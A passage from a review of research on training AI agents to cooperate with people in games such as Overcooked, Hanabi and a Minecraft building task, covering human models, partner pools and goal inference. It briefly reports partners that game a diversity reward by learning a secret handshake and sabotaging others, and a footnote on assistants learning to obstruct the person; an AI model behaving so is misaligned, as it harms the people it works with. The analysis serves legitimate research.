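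The assumption also fails when people differ from one another. Suppose again that four people in ten always take the plate and six never do. A clone that takes it 40% of the time matches the group's average exactly, but its error is 0.6 for each person who always takes the plate and 0.4 for each person who never does.

### What the Overcooked clones leave out

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) checked how much of human play the clones reproduce. They compared the human games recorded by Carroll and colleagues with games played by the clones in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. For each game, they calculated each player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. When they plotted these two shares, the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the area that the human games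 covered.

This comparison is a plot without a measure of overlap, and its two ratios leave out a lot, such as routes and timing. It is still informative because the clones learned from recordings in the same collection, yet failed to reproduce the variety among the people they imitated. Reproducing that variety is an easier test than predicting new people.

One likely reason is that a clone chooses each action from the current situation alone, so it blends different people's habits. Suppose a cook delivers all ten soups in half of the recorded games and none in the other half. A clone that delivers each soup with 50% probability matches the average, but it delivers all or none in only about one game in 500.

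Clones are also limited to the kitchens where people have been recorded. Yu and colleagues had no clones for the two kitchens with tomatoes that they added, so they tested with hand-written partners and real people. They trained their agent with a varied pool of partners and no human data.

### Starting from a competent player

A neural network normally starts with random weights, so a clone trained on a few games may never learn the basics of the task. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, start with the weights of a self-play agent and then train on the human data. The clone then only has to learn how people differ from a near-optimal cook. The method relies on people being closer to optimal than to random.

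They tested the idea on a family of about $10^{13}$ small kitchens. A simulated human, built partly from real data, played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens. Half of these games served as training data. The models cloned from this data received the full game state because it would be very hard to design features by hand that suit so many kitchens.

The ordinary clone delivered no soups in any of the five test kitchens. The clone that started with self-play weights did deliver soups, and its score was much closer to the simulated human's, yet the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy loss. People wait on about 55% of steps because the game runs fast, and the ordinary clone got a low loss mostly by giving too much probability to waiting. A clone can therefore predict most moves correctly without being a usable partner.

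Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. An agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent, so training with a bad human model can be worse than training without one. Letting the human data change only the last layer of the improved clone helped slightly.

The method needs self-play across the whole family of kitchens, which takes computing time but no people. No real people took part in the test. Yang and colleagues observe that people and self-play agents use similar strategies in these kitchens and differ mainly in speed, so self-play is a suitable starting point. In Hanabi, however, the self-play weights would contain a private code, and the clone might fall back on it wherever the human data gave no guidance.

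### Giving the simulated person consistent habits

Some human models need only the reward, not recordings from the particular kitchen. The most common is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person takes a course of action rises exponentially with the reward it earns. This model allows for mistakes but assumes that each one is independent of the others.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day. Their alternative applies the same exponential rule to whole policies:

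$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and a larger $\beta$ means that people are closer to optimal. Because a policy covers every situation, one action is evidence about later ones. Suppose a model initially assigns an 80% probability to someone habitually taking route B and 20% to route A, and people follow their habit nine days in ten. The model gives route A a 26% chance on the first day, 65% after the person has taken it for one day, and 90% after four days. A Boltzmann-rational model would keep its first-day prediction.

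There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the situation and a vector of random numbers, and each vector produces a different policy. They train it so that the policies score well and differ from each other. They then generate thousands of games from the policies and train a second network to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted people's moves no better than chance in real games from three Overcooked kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution used no human data except the player's earlier moves in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes, but it predicted nearly as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on recordings from the same kitchen.

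The evidence on cooperation is weaker. Agents trained with partners from the distribution outscored agents trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner in all three kitchens and approached the score of agents trained with a clone. But the test partner was a cloned human proxy. Agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, which is surprising because the method is designed around partners with consistent habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. The proxy may also have been a poor test, since a clone that blends several people's habits gives an agent less to adapt to than one person does.

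The method requires a known reward, and a separate distribution was computed for each kitchen. It also assumes that people are fairly close to optimal, so it could fail with complete beginners.

### Penalizing moves that people rarely make

An agent can also avoid a clone's errors by staying in situations where the clone is accurate. piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced, does this by penalizing unusual moves during planning. If $Q(a)$ is the estimated future reward from move $a$ and $\tau$ is a cloned policy, called the anchor, the planner chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

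$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ departs from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets how much a departure costs. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose people make a normal move 90% of the time and an odd one 0.1% of the time, and the odd move scores half a point higher in the simulation. Ignoring other moves, the planner makes the odd move about 0.2% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1, 14% if it is 0.1 and 96% if it is 0.05. The odd move becomes more likely than the normal one only when its advantage exceeds $\lambda \ln 900$, or $6.8\lambda$. A small advantage, which could easily come from an error in the clone, is therefore not enough to make the planner favor the odd move, but a large one is.

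Jacob and colleagues developed piKL because clones, models trained to imitate human players, are weaker than the strong players they imitate. A clone of chess players rated about 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them. The clone predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding planning with a suitable penalty for departing from the clone raised this to 54.3%. When the penalty was too small, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, planning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, piKL beat the clone in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves better.

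Hu, Wu and colleagues use the penalty at three points in Hanabi:

- To build better simulated people, they let a planner play with penalties of four different strengths and cloned 250,000 of its games. These simulated players averaged 21.8 to 22.7 with themselves, compared with 19.72 for the plain clone.
- While training the best response, they add a small penalty, so that the agent prefers the more human move when two moves are almost equally good.
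- During real games, the agent searches a few moves ahead and stays close to its trained policy unless the search finds a serious mistake.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played with a human expert, the plain best response to the clone, and the piKL agent, in random order, without knowing which was which. The players rated their own skill.

| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the piKL agent |
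|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All (56, including 2 newcomers) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents did better than human experts overall, but experts did best with each other. The difference between the agents is well within the margin of error. The plain best response did better here than the problems with clones would suggest, probably because its clone learned from hundreds of thousands of games, while the Overcooked clones had only a handful each.

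In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points and got a perfect score in 32% of games with the piKL agent, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference was significant at the .05 level (p = 0.097 for average score and p = 0.058 for perfect games). The piKL agent scored about one point lower with experts than in simulation, while the plain best response scored about two points lower, but the piKL agent's simulated score comes from a version that didn't search during play.

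The method needed 240,000 human games, and generating the games for the improved human model took another 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. Hu, Wu and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test the three parts separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. The penalty may also rule out good strategies that people would go along with but rarely start. In Counter Circuit, for example, an agent penalised for departing from the play of pairs who carried every onion round the ring would be slow to start passing onions over the counter. Laidlaw and colleagues later used piKL to simulate players in their Minecraft game.

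### Collecting new data with the current agent

Carroll and colleagues proposed a more direct fix but didn't test it. Researchers would periodically record people playing with the current agent, retrain the clone on the new recordings and continue training the agent. If the agent has learned to leave plates at a spot where only the clone takes them, the new recordings will show people ignoring the plates, and the retrained clone will ignore them too.

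The side-by-side argument for the bound still works if the clone is accurate on average, at each step, in the situations the agent reaches with real people. Recordings of people with the current agent are a sample of those situations, so researchers can measure the error there instead of assuming it is small.

Paying people to play seems fairly cheap, at least in Overcooked. At five moves a second, one person produces about as many steps in an hour as Carroll and colleagues collected from pairs in each kitchen. Ten rounds, each with an hour of play in each of the five kitchens, would cost about $1,000 at the wage Zhang and colleagues paid, compared with $41,000 for a single training run with people throughout. A game like Hanabi might need far more data per round.

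It is harder to say how many rounds would be enough. Each retraining changes the agent, which may then find another error in the clone. People also adapt to the agent, so a clone trained on these recordings may copy habits they picked up from the old agent, such as keeping clear of its fixed route in Cramped Room. Some participants will also get in the agent's way on purpose, as some did in the 2019 study.

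New recordings also correct the clone only when it overrates a strategy, because the agent then uses that strategy with people and it fails. If the clone underrates a strategy, the agent never tries it, so the recordings don't show how people would respond. An agent that always carries plates itself, for example, would never offer anyone a plate, and the retrained clone would be no better at predicting whether people would take one. To find out, researchers would have to make the agent offer plates sometimes, even though its training favours carrying them.

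## Building a varied pool of training partners

A cloned player is a single guess about how people behave, and training exploits whatever the guess gets wrong. Researchers can instead train an agent with many partners that behave differently from one another, none of which has to resemble a real person. An agent that must do well with all of them has a reason to watch its partner and adjust, and the hope is that this carries over to people. If the pool has $K$ partners with fixed policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_A$ that maximizes its average score:

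$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_A, \pi_k)$$

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues proposed a simple way to fill the pool in 2021, which they called fictitious co-play. It uses no human data.

1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs of a billion steps each. The runs differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: the untrained network, the copy whose score was closest to half the final score, and the fully trained agent. This gives 96 partners.
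3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each round.

Separate runs can settle on different conventions, so the new agent can't rely on any one of them. Copies saved earlier in training act as less skilled players, and self-play produces them without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent adapts. Its network has a memory, so it can use what its partner did earlier in the round.

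In the plate example, an agent earns 10 if its partner takes the plate and 6 if it carries the plate itself. Suppose half the partners in the pool take the plate 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Handing over every plate earns 5.25 on average, so an agent that treats all partners alike will always carry and earn 6. An agent that knows which kind of partner it has can hand plates only to the reliable takers and earn 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.75.

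The agent can find this out with a trial offer, which loses 0.75 points on average. The chance that the partner is a reliable taker rises from 50% to 90% if it takes the plate and falls to 5% if it doesn't. An agent that hands over the second plate only if the first handover worked earns an average of 7.41 points on that plate, close to 7.75.

A person who takes the plate 40% of the time matches neither type. If this person takes the first plate, the agent estimates an 87% chance that the next handover will work. It then loses 2 points on average with each further offer until refusals change its estimate.

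The agent makes a more lasting mistake with a person who takes 75% of plates. Handing plates to this person would earn an average of 7.5 each, but a quarter of the time they don't take the first one. Based on the types in the pool, the agent is then 95% sure it has a poor taker, and a second offer isn't worth making unless at least 25 plates remain. If fewer remain, it carries them all and never discovers its mistake. The agent can learn to recognise its partner only as one of the types in the pool.

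### What the early copies contribute

Strouse and colleagues tested their agent with three groups of partners it had not trained with: a human proxy cloned from recorded games, 60 copies of self-play agents from other runs, and untrained networks. They also trained agents with altered pools, some without the earlier copies and some with partners whose networks varied in size and in whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups per round across the five kitchens.

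| Test partner | Full pool | No earlier copies | Varied networks | Varied networks, no earlier copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents from other runs | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier copies cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. The number of self-play agents mattered less. A pool of four agents and their earlier copies led to 8.4 soups with the proxy, compared with 4.7 for 32 fully trained agents alone. The score levelled off at around 32 agents, with 10.4 soups for 64 and 10.8 for 128.

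The scores with untrained networks are weaker evidence than the scores with the proxy. The full pool already contains untrained networks, which behave much like one another, while the proxy is less similar to any partner in the pool. An early copy often stands still or blocks the way, so the agent probably learns to do more of the work itself and to get around its partner, and both skills are useful with a beginner.

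### The test with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each kitchen, with the agents in varying order, and compared their last two partners after every second round. The fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups with people than a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 trained together, or an agent trained with a cloned human (p < 0.001 for each). It also beat the version trained without earlier copies. Participants preferred it to all the other agents, although its advantage over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

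The recorded games suggest why. People stood still for most of each round, which a self-play agent's training partner rarely does. The fictitious co-play agent moved on 35% of steps overall. It moved more often than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where the players can't block each other. This probably means it got stuck behind people less often.

The fictitious co-play agent also used the pots more evenly than the other agents. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured the difference between the two pots' shares of use, where 0 means equal use and 1 means that a player used only one pot. The difference was 0.11 for the fictitious co-play agent and 0.14 for people, while all the other agents strongly preferred one pot. The researchers didn't directly test whether more even pot use led to the extra soups, but it is plausible because Carroll and colleagues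 had seen self-play agents wait at one pot while people filled the other.

The agent also beat the clone-trained agent when both played with the human proxy, even though the proxy is itself a clone. But the clone-trained agent had practised with one partner and the other with 96, so this doesn't show that human data is less useful than variety. The clones also learned from little data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between the training clone and the proxy. A fairer test would train an agent with many different clones. Strouse and colleagues cite simulation results in which several clones produced a more robust agent than one did, and they suggest testing this with people.

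The study also qualifies the earlier finding that training a population together doesn't help. Carroll and colleagues had used only three agents. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 together, and these did significantly better than self-play and delivered about as many soups with people as the clone-trained agent. They suspect that three agents were too few to stay different from one another.

They also list limitations of their method. Researchers have to choose the pool by hand, and a more complex game might need an impractically large one. The method needs a known, fixed reward, so the agent learns to do one task with different people but doesn't learn what each person wants. If the reward poorly matches how people approach the task, every partner in the pool will pursue the wrong goal.

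### Partners with different preferences

Distant Tomato, a kitchen that Yu and colleagues added to the game, shows how that last problem arises. Players there can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. All the self-play agents therefore learned to make onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When its partner started a tomato soup, this agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Varying the random starting weights had produced no partner that preferred tomatoes, because onions were the better choice in self-play.

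Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each partner a private reward. They list events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and count them in a vector $\phi$. They then draw a random weight for each event and train the partner to maximize

$$R_w = \phi(s, a_1, a_2)^\top w$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two players' actions, and $w$ is the vector of weights. The player it trains with still maximizes the game's own reward. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes keeps fetching them even though onion soup is quicker.

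The researchers prove that some private reward can account for any fixed way of playing. This is a weak result, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good and so already satisfies it. In practice, what matters is whether random weights produce habits that people have, and that depends on the list of events the researchers have to write for each game.

Many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues kept only partners whose event counts differed. They filled half the final pool of 36 with varied partners that pursued the game's own reward. Keeping the duplicates increased the pool to 54, but the agent then did much worse with human proxies in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

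The plate example suggests one reason. If reliable takers make up nine-tenths of the pool instead of half, an agent that always hands plates over earns 8.65 points per plate, and one that recognises its partner earns 9.15. The advantage of recognising its partner falls from 1.75 points per plate to 0.5.

In Distant Tomato, the agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while the fictitious co-play agent scored 15.6. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played freely and ranked the agents before trying to score as highly as they could.

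People clearly preferred the new agent in free play. In the scoring rounds, it did about as well as the other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. It did better in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions over the counter. In Many Orders, the other new kitchen, it scored 382.5 while the others scored between 317 and 324, mainly because it used a pot that they did not use.

The tomato problem was milder with people than with the scripted partner. The other agents added the wrong ingredient to a pot containing tomatoes about 0.4 times per round, compared with 0.21 times for the new agent. The new agent also correctly added tomatoes 1.41 times per round, which the others never did. When people made onion soup, all the agents scored between 325 and 344. Preferences therefore matter most when a partner insists on the slower recipe, which people trying to score highly often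 don't do.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Instead of listing preferences, researchers can reward the partners for variety. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which adds a bonus to the partners' reward:

$$r_t + \alpha\, H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's reward at step $t$, $\bar\pi$ is the average of the partners' policies, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the average policy spreads its probability over many actions.

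Suppose two partners meet an obstacle and can go left or right. If both always go left, the entropy of their average policy is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It is also $\ln 2$ if both choose left or right with equal probability, so the entropy bonus doesn't distinguish partners with different conventions from partners with none.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished these cases with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the partners' average policy minus their average individual entropy. It is 0.69 for the partners with opposite conventions and 0 for the partners that act at random. Across the five standard kitchens, MEP's pool scored 0.336 and fictitious co-play's scored 0.309. In Forced Coordination, two of the eight partners in the MEP pool were almost identical.

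A more direct approach is to train partners that are incompatible with each other. Each new partner gets a high reward for doing well with copies of itself and a penalty for doing well with the existing partners. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, explain that a partner can exploit this reward by learning a secret handshake, such as stepping into a particular corner at the start. If the other player does the same, it must be a copy, and they cook together. If not, the partner sabotages the game. It then earns the maximum reward for being different without having learned another way to cook.

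Such a partner represents people poorly, because a person has no reason to obstruct a teammate for missing a secret signal. CoMeDi, one of the methods that train incompatible partners, tries to prevent this obstruction by starting some rounds from situations that arose with a copy and others from situations that arose with a different partner. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the incentive to be uncooperative remains.

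In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, CoMeDi had the most varied pool, with a score of 0.429, and their own pool had the lowest score, 0.299. The agent trained with their pool still did better with people than the CoMeDi agent, so a more varied pool doesn't always lead to a better teammate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, though, because their agent also trained in many kitchens.

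### Generating partners and choosing the hard ones

GAMMA, which Chaudhary and colleagues build on, replaces the list of partners with a model that can generate new ones. It starts from recorded games between simulated partners. An encoder network compresses each game into a short vector $z$, and a decoder network predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far.

Training also keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so researchers can draw a random $z$ and have the decoder act as a partner that may not have existed before. Two nearby vectors should give similar partners, and a vector between them should give a mixture of their habits.

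Drawing $z$ at random spends much of the training on partners that the agent already handles well. Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, trains a second network, the adversary, to choose the vectors. The obvious aim would be to minimize the pair's score, but the adversary then learns to choose incompetent partners. In one case it chose a partner that stood in a corner. GOAT instead maximizes an estimate of regret, which is the score that a better agent could have gained:

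$$\text{Regret} = J(\pi_P, \pi_P) - J(\pi_P, \pi_A)$$

where $\pi_P$ is the generated partner. Suppose one partner scores 200 with a copy of itself but 80 with the agent. Its regret is 120, so the agent has something to learn. A partner that stands still scores 0 with a copy and perhaps 60 with the agent, which cooks alone. Its regret is −60, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. The decoder's weights stay fixed, so the adversary can choose among the behaviours that the decoder can produce but can't teach it to sabotage the game.

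A weakness of the formula is that a partner's score with a copy of itself can be far below what it could achieve with a suitable teammate. A partner that only fills pots scores 0 with a copy of itself because neither one delivers soup, but it could do very well with an agent that delivers. GOAT would treat this partner like the one standing still, even though people who specialize in one job are common teammates. In Strouse and colleagues' study, some participants commented that choosing separate roles was the most efficient way to work.

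Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people to play one round with each of six agents, in Counter Circuit or in a kitchen with two recipes. In the two-recipe kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, it beat the agents trained with fictitious co-play, CoMeDi or a human clone, but not those trained with MEP or GAMMA.

The analysis behind the ranking in the two-recipe kitchen is questionable. With 40 people, each agent played about 40 games in total, yet one reported p-value is around $10^{-180}$. An ordinary test could hardly produce that from so few games, so the analysis probably treated smaller units, such as individual time steps, as independent. The 38% difference may be real, but the p-values don't show how likely it is to appear again with other people.

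### Varying the kitchen, the route and the partner's reflexes

Another approach is to vary the training environment. An agent that always plays in one kitchen can learn to use only the top pot. If the pots move every round, that habit stops working and the agent needs a more general rule. In cross-environment cooperation (CEC), an agent trains by self-play in many automatically generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which this training alone produced agents that could cooperate with people.

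But some conventions work in any layout. A simpler game that Zhang and colleagues tested has two goals, and both players have to stand on the same one. A pair could choose the goal on the left wherever the goals are. With a new partner and new goal positions, the CEC agent scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

Their method combines the two. They train six agents by self-play across generated kitchens, keep an early, middle and late copy of each, and train a new agent with these frozen copies in generated kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. Without this task, the agents did worse in cross-play.

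Zhang and colleagues tested the result with 73 people. Each person played one 200-step round with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest, even though it had never trained in these kitchens and four of the other five had trained specifically for them. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The other agents were trained with fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, which rewards the agent for identifying its partner. The comparison did not include GAMMA or GOAT.

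Kang and colleagues get a similar effect without changing the kitchen. They pick a situation from earlier games and penalize a partner for coming close to it. If the situation involves standing at a certain point in a corridor, the partner has to find another route. The agent spends half its training with a copy of itself and half with such a partner, and it isn't told which situation the partner is avoiding.

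A partner that avoids essential situations, such as picking up a dish, can't cook. The method therefore estimates how much each penalty lowers the score and gradually stops using the ones that lower it most. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate runs scored 168 together, compared with 38 when trained without the penalized partners and 119 when the method chose situations without considering how much the penalties lowered the score.

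Kang and colleagues compared their method with several others, including E3T, which makes 30% of a self-play partner's moves random. The E3T results bear on whether Carroll and colleagues' best-response agent did well only because its partner was erratic. Agents from separate E3T runs scored 38 together in Counter Circuit, compared with 32 for plain self-play and 107 for fictitious co-play, which uses a pool of different partners. In Coordination Ring the scores were 98, 41 and 166. Random moves helped in Coordination Ring but hardly at all in Counter Circuit, and a pool of different partners helped much more in both. These scores come from programs playing together, so they don't settle the question for people.

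Kang and colleagues also ran a study in which 40 people each played a one-minute round with each of seven agents in each of the five kitchens. Their agent scored highest in every kitchen and collided with people least often per soup delivered. However, they had tuned the size of the penalty and the number of avoided situations separately for each kitchen, which may explain part of the advantage.

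Human partners also differ in their reflexes. Simmons and colleagues built a pool of 45 partners for their spacecraft-landing game, each with its own reaction time and threshold for noticing changes in speed or tilt. After each action, a partner must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before acting again, and it must hold a key down for at least 80 milliseconds. A partner that notices only changes of 10% or more continues to act on the old speed when the craft slows from 50 to 46, and registers the change at 45.

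These partners pursue the game's ordinary reward, so their mistakes come from human limits rather than incomplete training, as a half-trained network's do. Simmons and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do, and that agents trained with them match the strongest alternatives in cross-play. The team has planned a study with people but has not yet run it. The method adds no variety in partners' goals or conventions.

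### Recognising the partner during play

A varied pool helps most if the agent works out whom it is playing with. To look for signs of this, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from their agent's internal network activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the round went on. The same test failed on the CEC agent, which had only trained with copies of itself.

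The agent's actions also changed with its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot farther up contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearest pot, presumably because the partner will reliably add the third. With a weak partner, it more often goes to the farther pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. This is the same kind of choice as whether to hand over a plate or carry it.

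When the researchers applied the classifier to games with human players, the players it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network captures a partner's general level of skill and not its specific intentions. An agent may therefore distinguish a beginner from an expert but fail to predict that a particular expert always goes clockwise.

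### Where the rankings conflict

| Study | What makes the partners differ | People | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Random starts and stages of training | 114, five kitchens | Beat self-play, joint training and the clone-trained agent |
| Yu and colleagues | Private rewards | 60, five kitchens | Level with rivals in two kitchens, better in Counter Circuit and Many Orders; in Distant Tomato, better with tomato cooks |
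| Chaudhary and colleagues | An adversary's choice of generated partners | 40, two kitchens | Best in one kitchen, level with MEP and GAMMA in the other |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random starts, stages of training and generated kitchens | 73, two kitchens | Best of six agents |
| Kang and colleagues | Situations that partners avoid | 40, five kitchens | Best of seven agents in every kitchen |

In each study, the researchers' own method came first or tied for first, but methods that appear in several studies ranked differently from one study to another. In Counter Circuit, for example, Chaudhary and colleagues found that MEP did as well as GOAT when paired with people, while fictitious co-play did worse than GOAT. MEP also scored higher than fictitious co-play with Yu and colleagues' cloned human proxies, at about 110 to 94. But when Kang and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, fictitious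 co-play scored 107, MEP 83, GAMMA 74 and CEC 52.

Differences in the test partners may account for part of this. An agent can do well with others trained by the same method and badly with people, as the Hanabi agents did. The versions of the methods differ too. Kang and colleagues used only four partners for MEP, where Yu and colleagues used 36. Their fictitious co-play pool had no untrained partners, because they saved its first copies after 10 million steps. They also trained CEC in five kitchens, although the method's main idea is to train in a great many.

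Such details can matter more than the choice of method. Yu and colleagues' version of fictitious co-play scored 283 with a human proxy in one position of Asymmetric Advantages, while the best published score for any method was 141. The methods they compared there differed by less than 20 points. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one because its developers ran a weak version of the old one.

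Fictitious co-play is the only method that all five studies tested with people. In each of the four later studies, it did worse than the newer method in at least one kitchen, which is fairly good evidence that researchers can improve on its pool. None of these studies compares any two of GOAT, state blocking, private rewards, and the combination of varied partners and kitchens, so they don't show which improvement is best.

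## Training an assistant that must infer the person's goal

Both cooks in Overcooked know that delivering soup earns points, so a simulated partner only has to act like a person. An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal also needs a human model to infer that goal from the person's actions. If the model is wrong, the assistant can skilfully build the wrong thing.

### One human model, two jobs

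In an assistance game, the person's policy $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability that someone with goal $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The assistant can't observe $\theta$, so its policy $\pi_A$ depends on the history of situations and actions so far. Over $T$ steps, the pair's expected total reward is

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\Big]$$

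where $R$ is the shared reward, $a^H_t$ and $a^A_t$ are the two players' actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount rate of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Once researchers fix the person's policy, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is $\theta$. The assistant starts with a prior belief $b_1(\theta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action:

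$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t(\theta')\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')}$$

The denominator is the probability the assistant assigned to the action before seeing it. The human model therefore both predicts the person's next action and determines how strongly that action counts as evidence for each goal.

This update assumes that the person's goal stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses repeated games in which the person's preference can change from round to round, which would make older actions weaker evidence of the current preference.

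### A worked example: two red bricks

A person is collecting bricks for house A or house B, and the assistant initially considers the two equally likely. According to the human model, people building A pick a red brick 90% of the time and people building B pick one 20% of the time. The true rates are 60% and 50%. After two red picks, the assistant's belief in A is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.2^2} = 95\%, \qquad \text{but it should be} \qquad \frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} = 59\%$$

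Suppose fetching the remaining bricks earns 10 points if the assistant has the right house and loses 20 if it has the wrong one. Asking first loses 2 points but guarantees the right house, for a total of 8. An assistant that is 95% sure the person wants A expects to earn 8.6 by fetching immediately, so it doesn't ask. But people who have picked two red bricks want A only 59% of the time, so fetching immediately loses 2.3 points on average.

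Watching for longer may not help. Each red pick multiplies the assistant's odds on A by 4.5, and each pick of another colour divides them by 8, so the odds on A rise in the long run only if people pick red more than 58% of the time. If people building A pick red 60% of the time, the odds rise slowly. If the true rate were 55%, the odds would fall and the assistant would become ever more certain that these people want B. An accurate model would eventually identify both groups, since people building A would still pick red more often than people building B.

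The error is also easy to miss in testing. If half of people want each house, the model correctly predicts that 55% of first picks will be red.

A model that predicts the person's actions better for each goal can still be worse for inferring their goal. In the table below, the first model is off by 15 points for both houses and the second by 30, but the second leads to a more accurate belief about the goal.

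| | Red picks, house A | Red picks, house B | Belief in A after two red picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| First model | 75% | 35% | 82% |
| Second model | 90% | 80% | 56% |

Inferring the goal depends on the ratio between the rates for different goals, whereas prediction depends on the rates themselves. People building A are 1.2 times as likely to pick red as people building B. This ratio is nearly right in the second model but is 2.1 in the first.

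Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that one model can predict people's actions better than another yet infer their goals worse. In their example, one model makes nine recorded actions four times as probable as another model does, but it gives the people's true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The example depends partly on a wrong prior, because the inference treats two goals as equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data. With the right prior, the better predictor would also infer the goals better. The brick example has the right prior, so a better predictor can infer goals worse even without a wrong prior.

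### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an assistant can infer goals in a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The person and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, placing and breaking blocks. An action earns 1 point if it reduces the number of blocks they still have to place or break to finish the house, and loses 1 point if it increases that number.

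The assistant was first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a model that imitated human players. It learned to build almost nothing. It didn't know the house plan, so most of its early blocks were wrong, and the clearest thing it could learn from the noisy reward was to stop placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a temporary bonus for choosing the right type of block, raised the share of the house it built to 7.2%.

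In a footnote, Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous because it may learn to stop the person from acting. Suppose a house needs two more blocks and the person is about to place both. With a shared reward, the assistant gains 2 points by staying out of the way. If only its own blocks count, it gains nothing unless it places them first, so it has a reason to get in the person's way.

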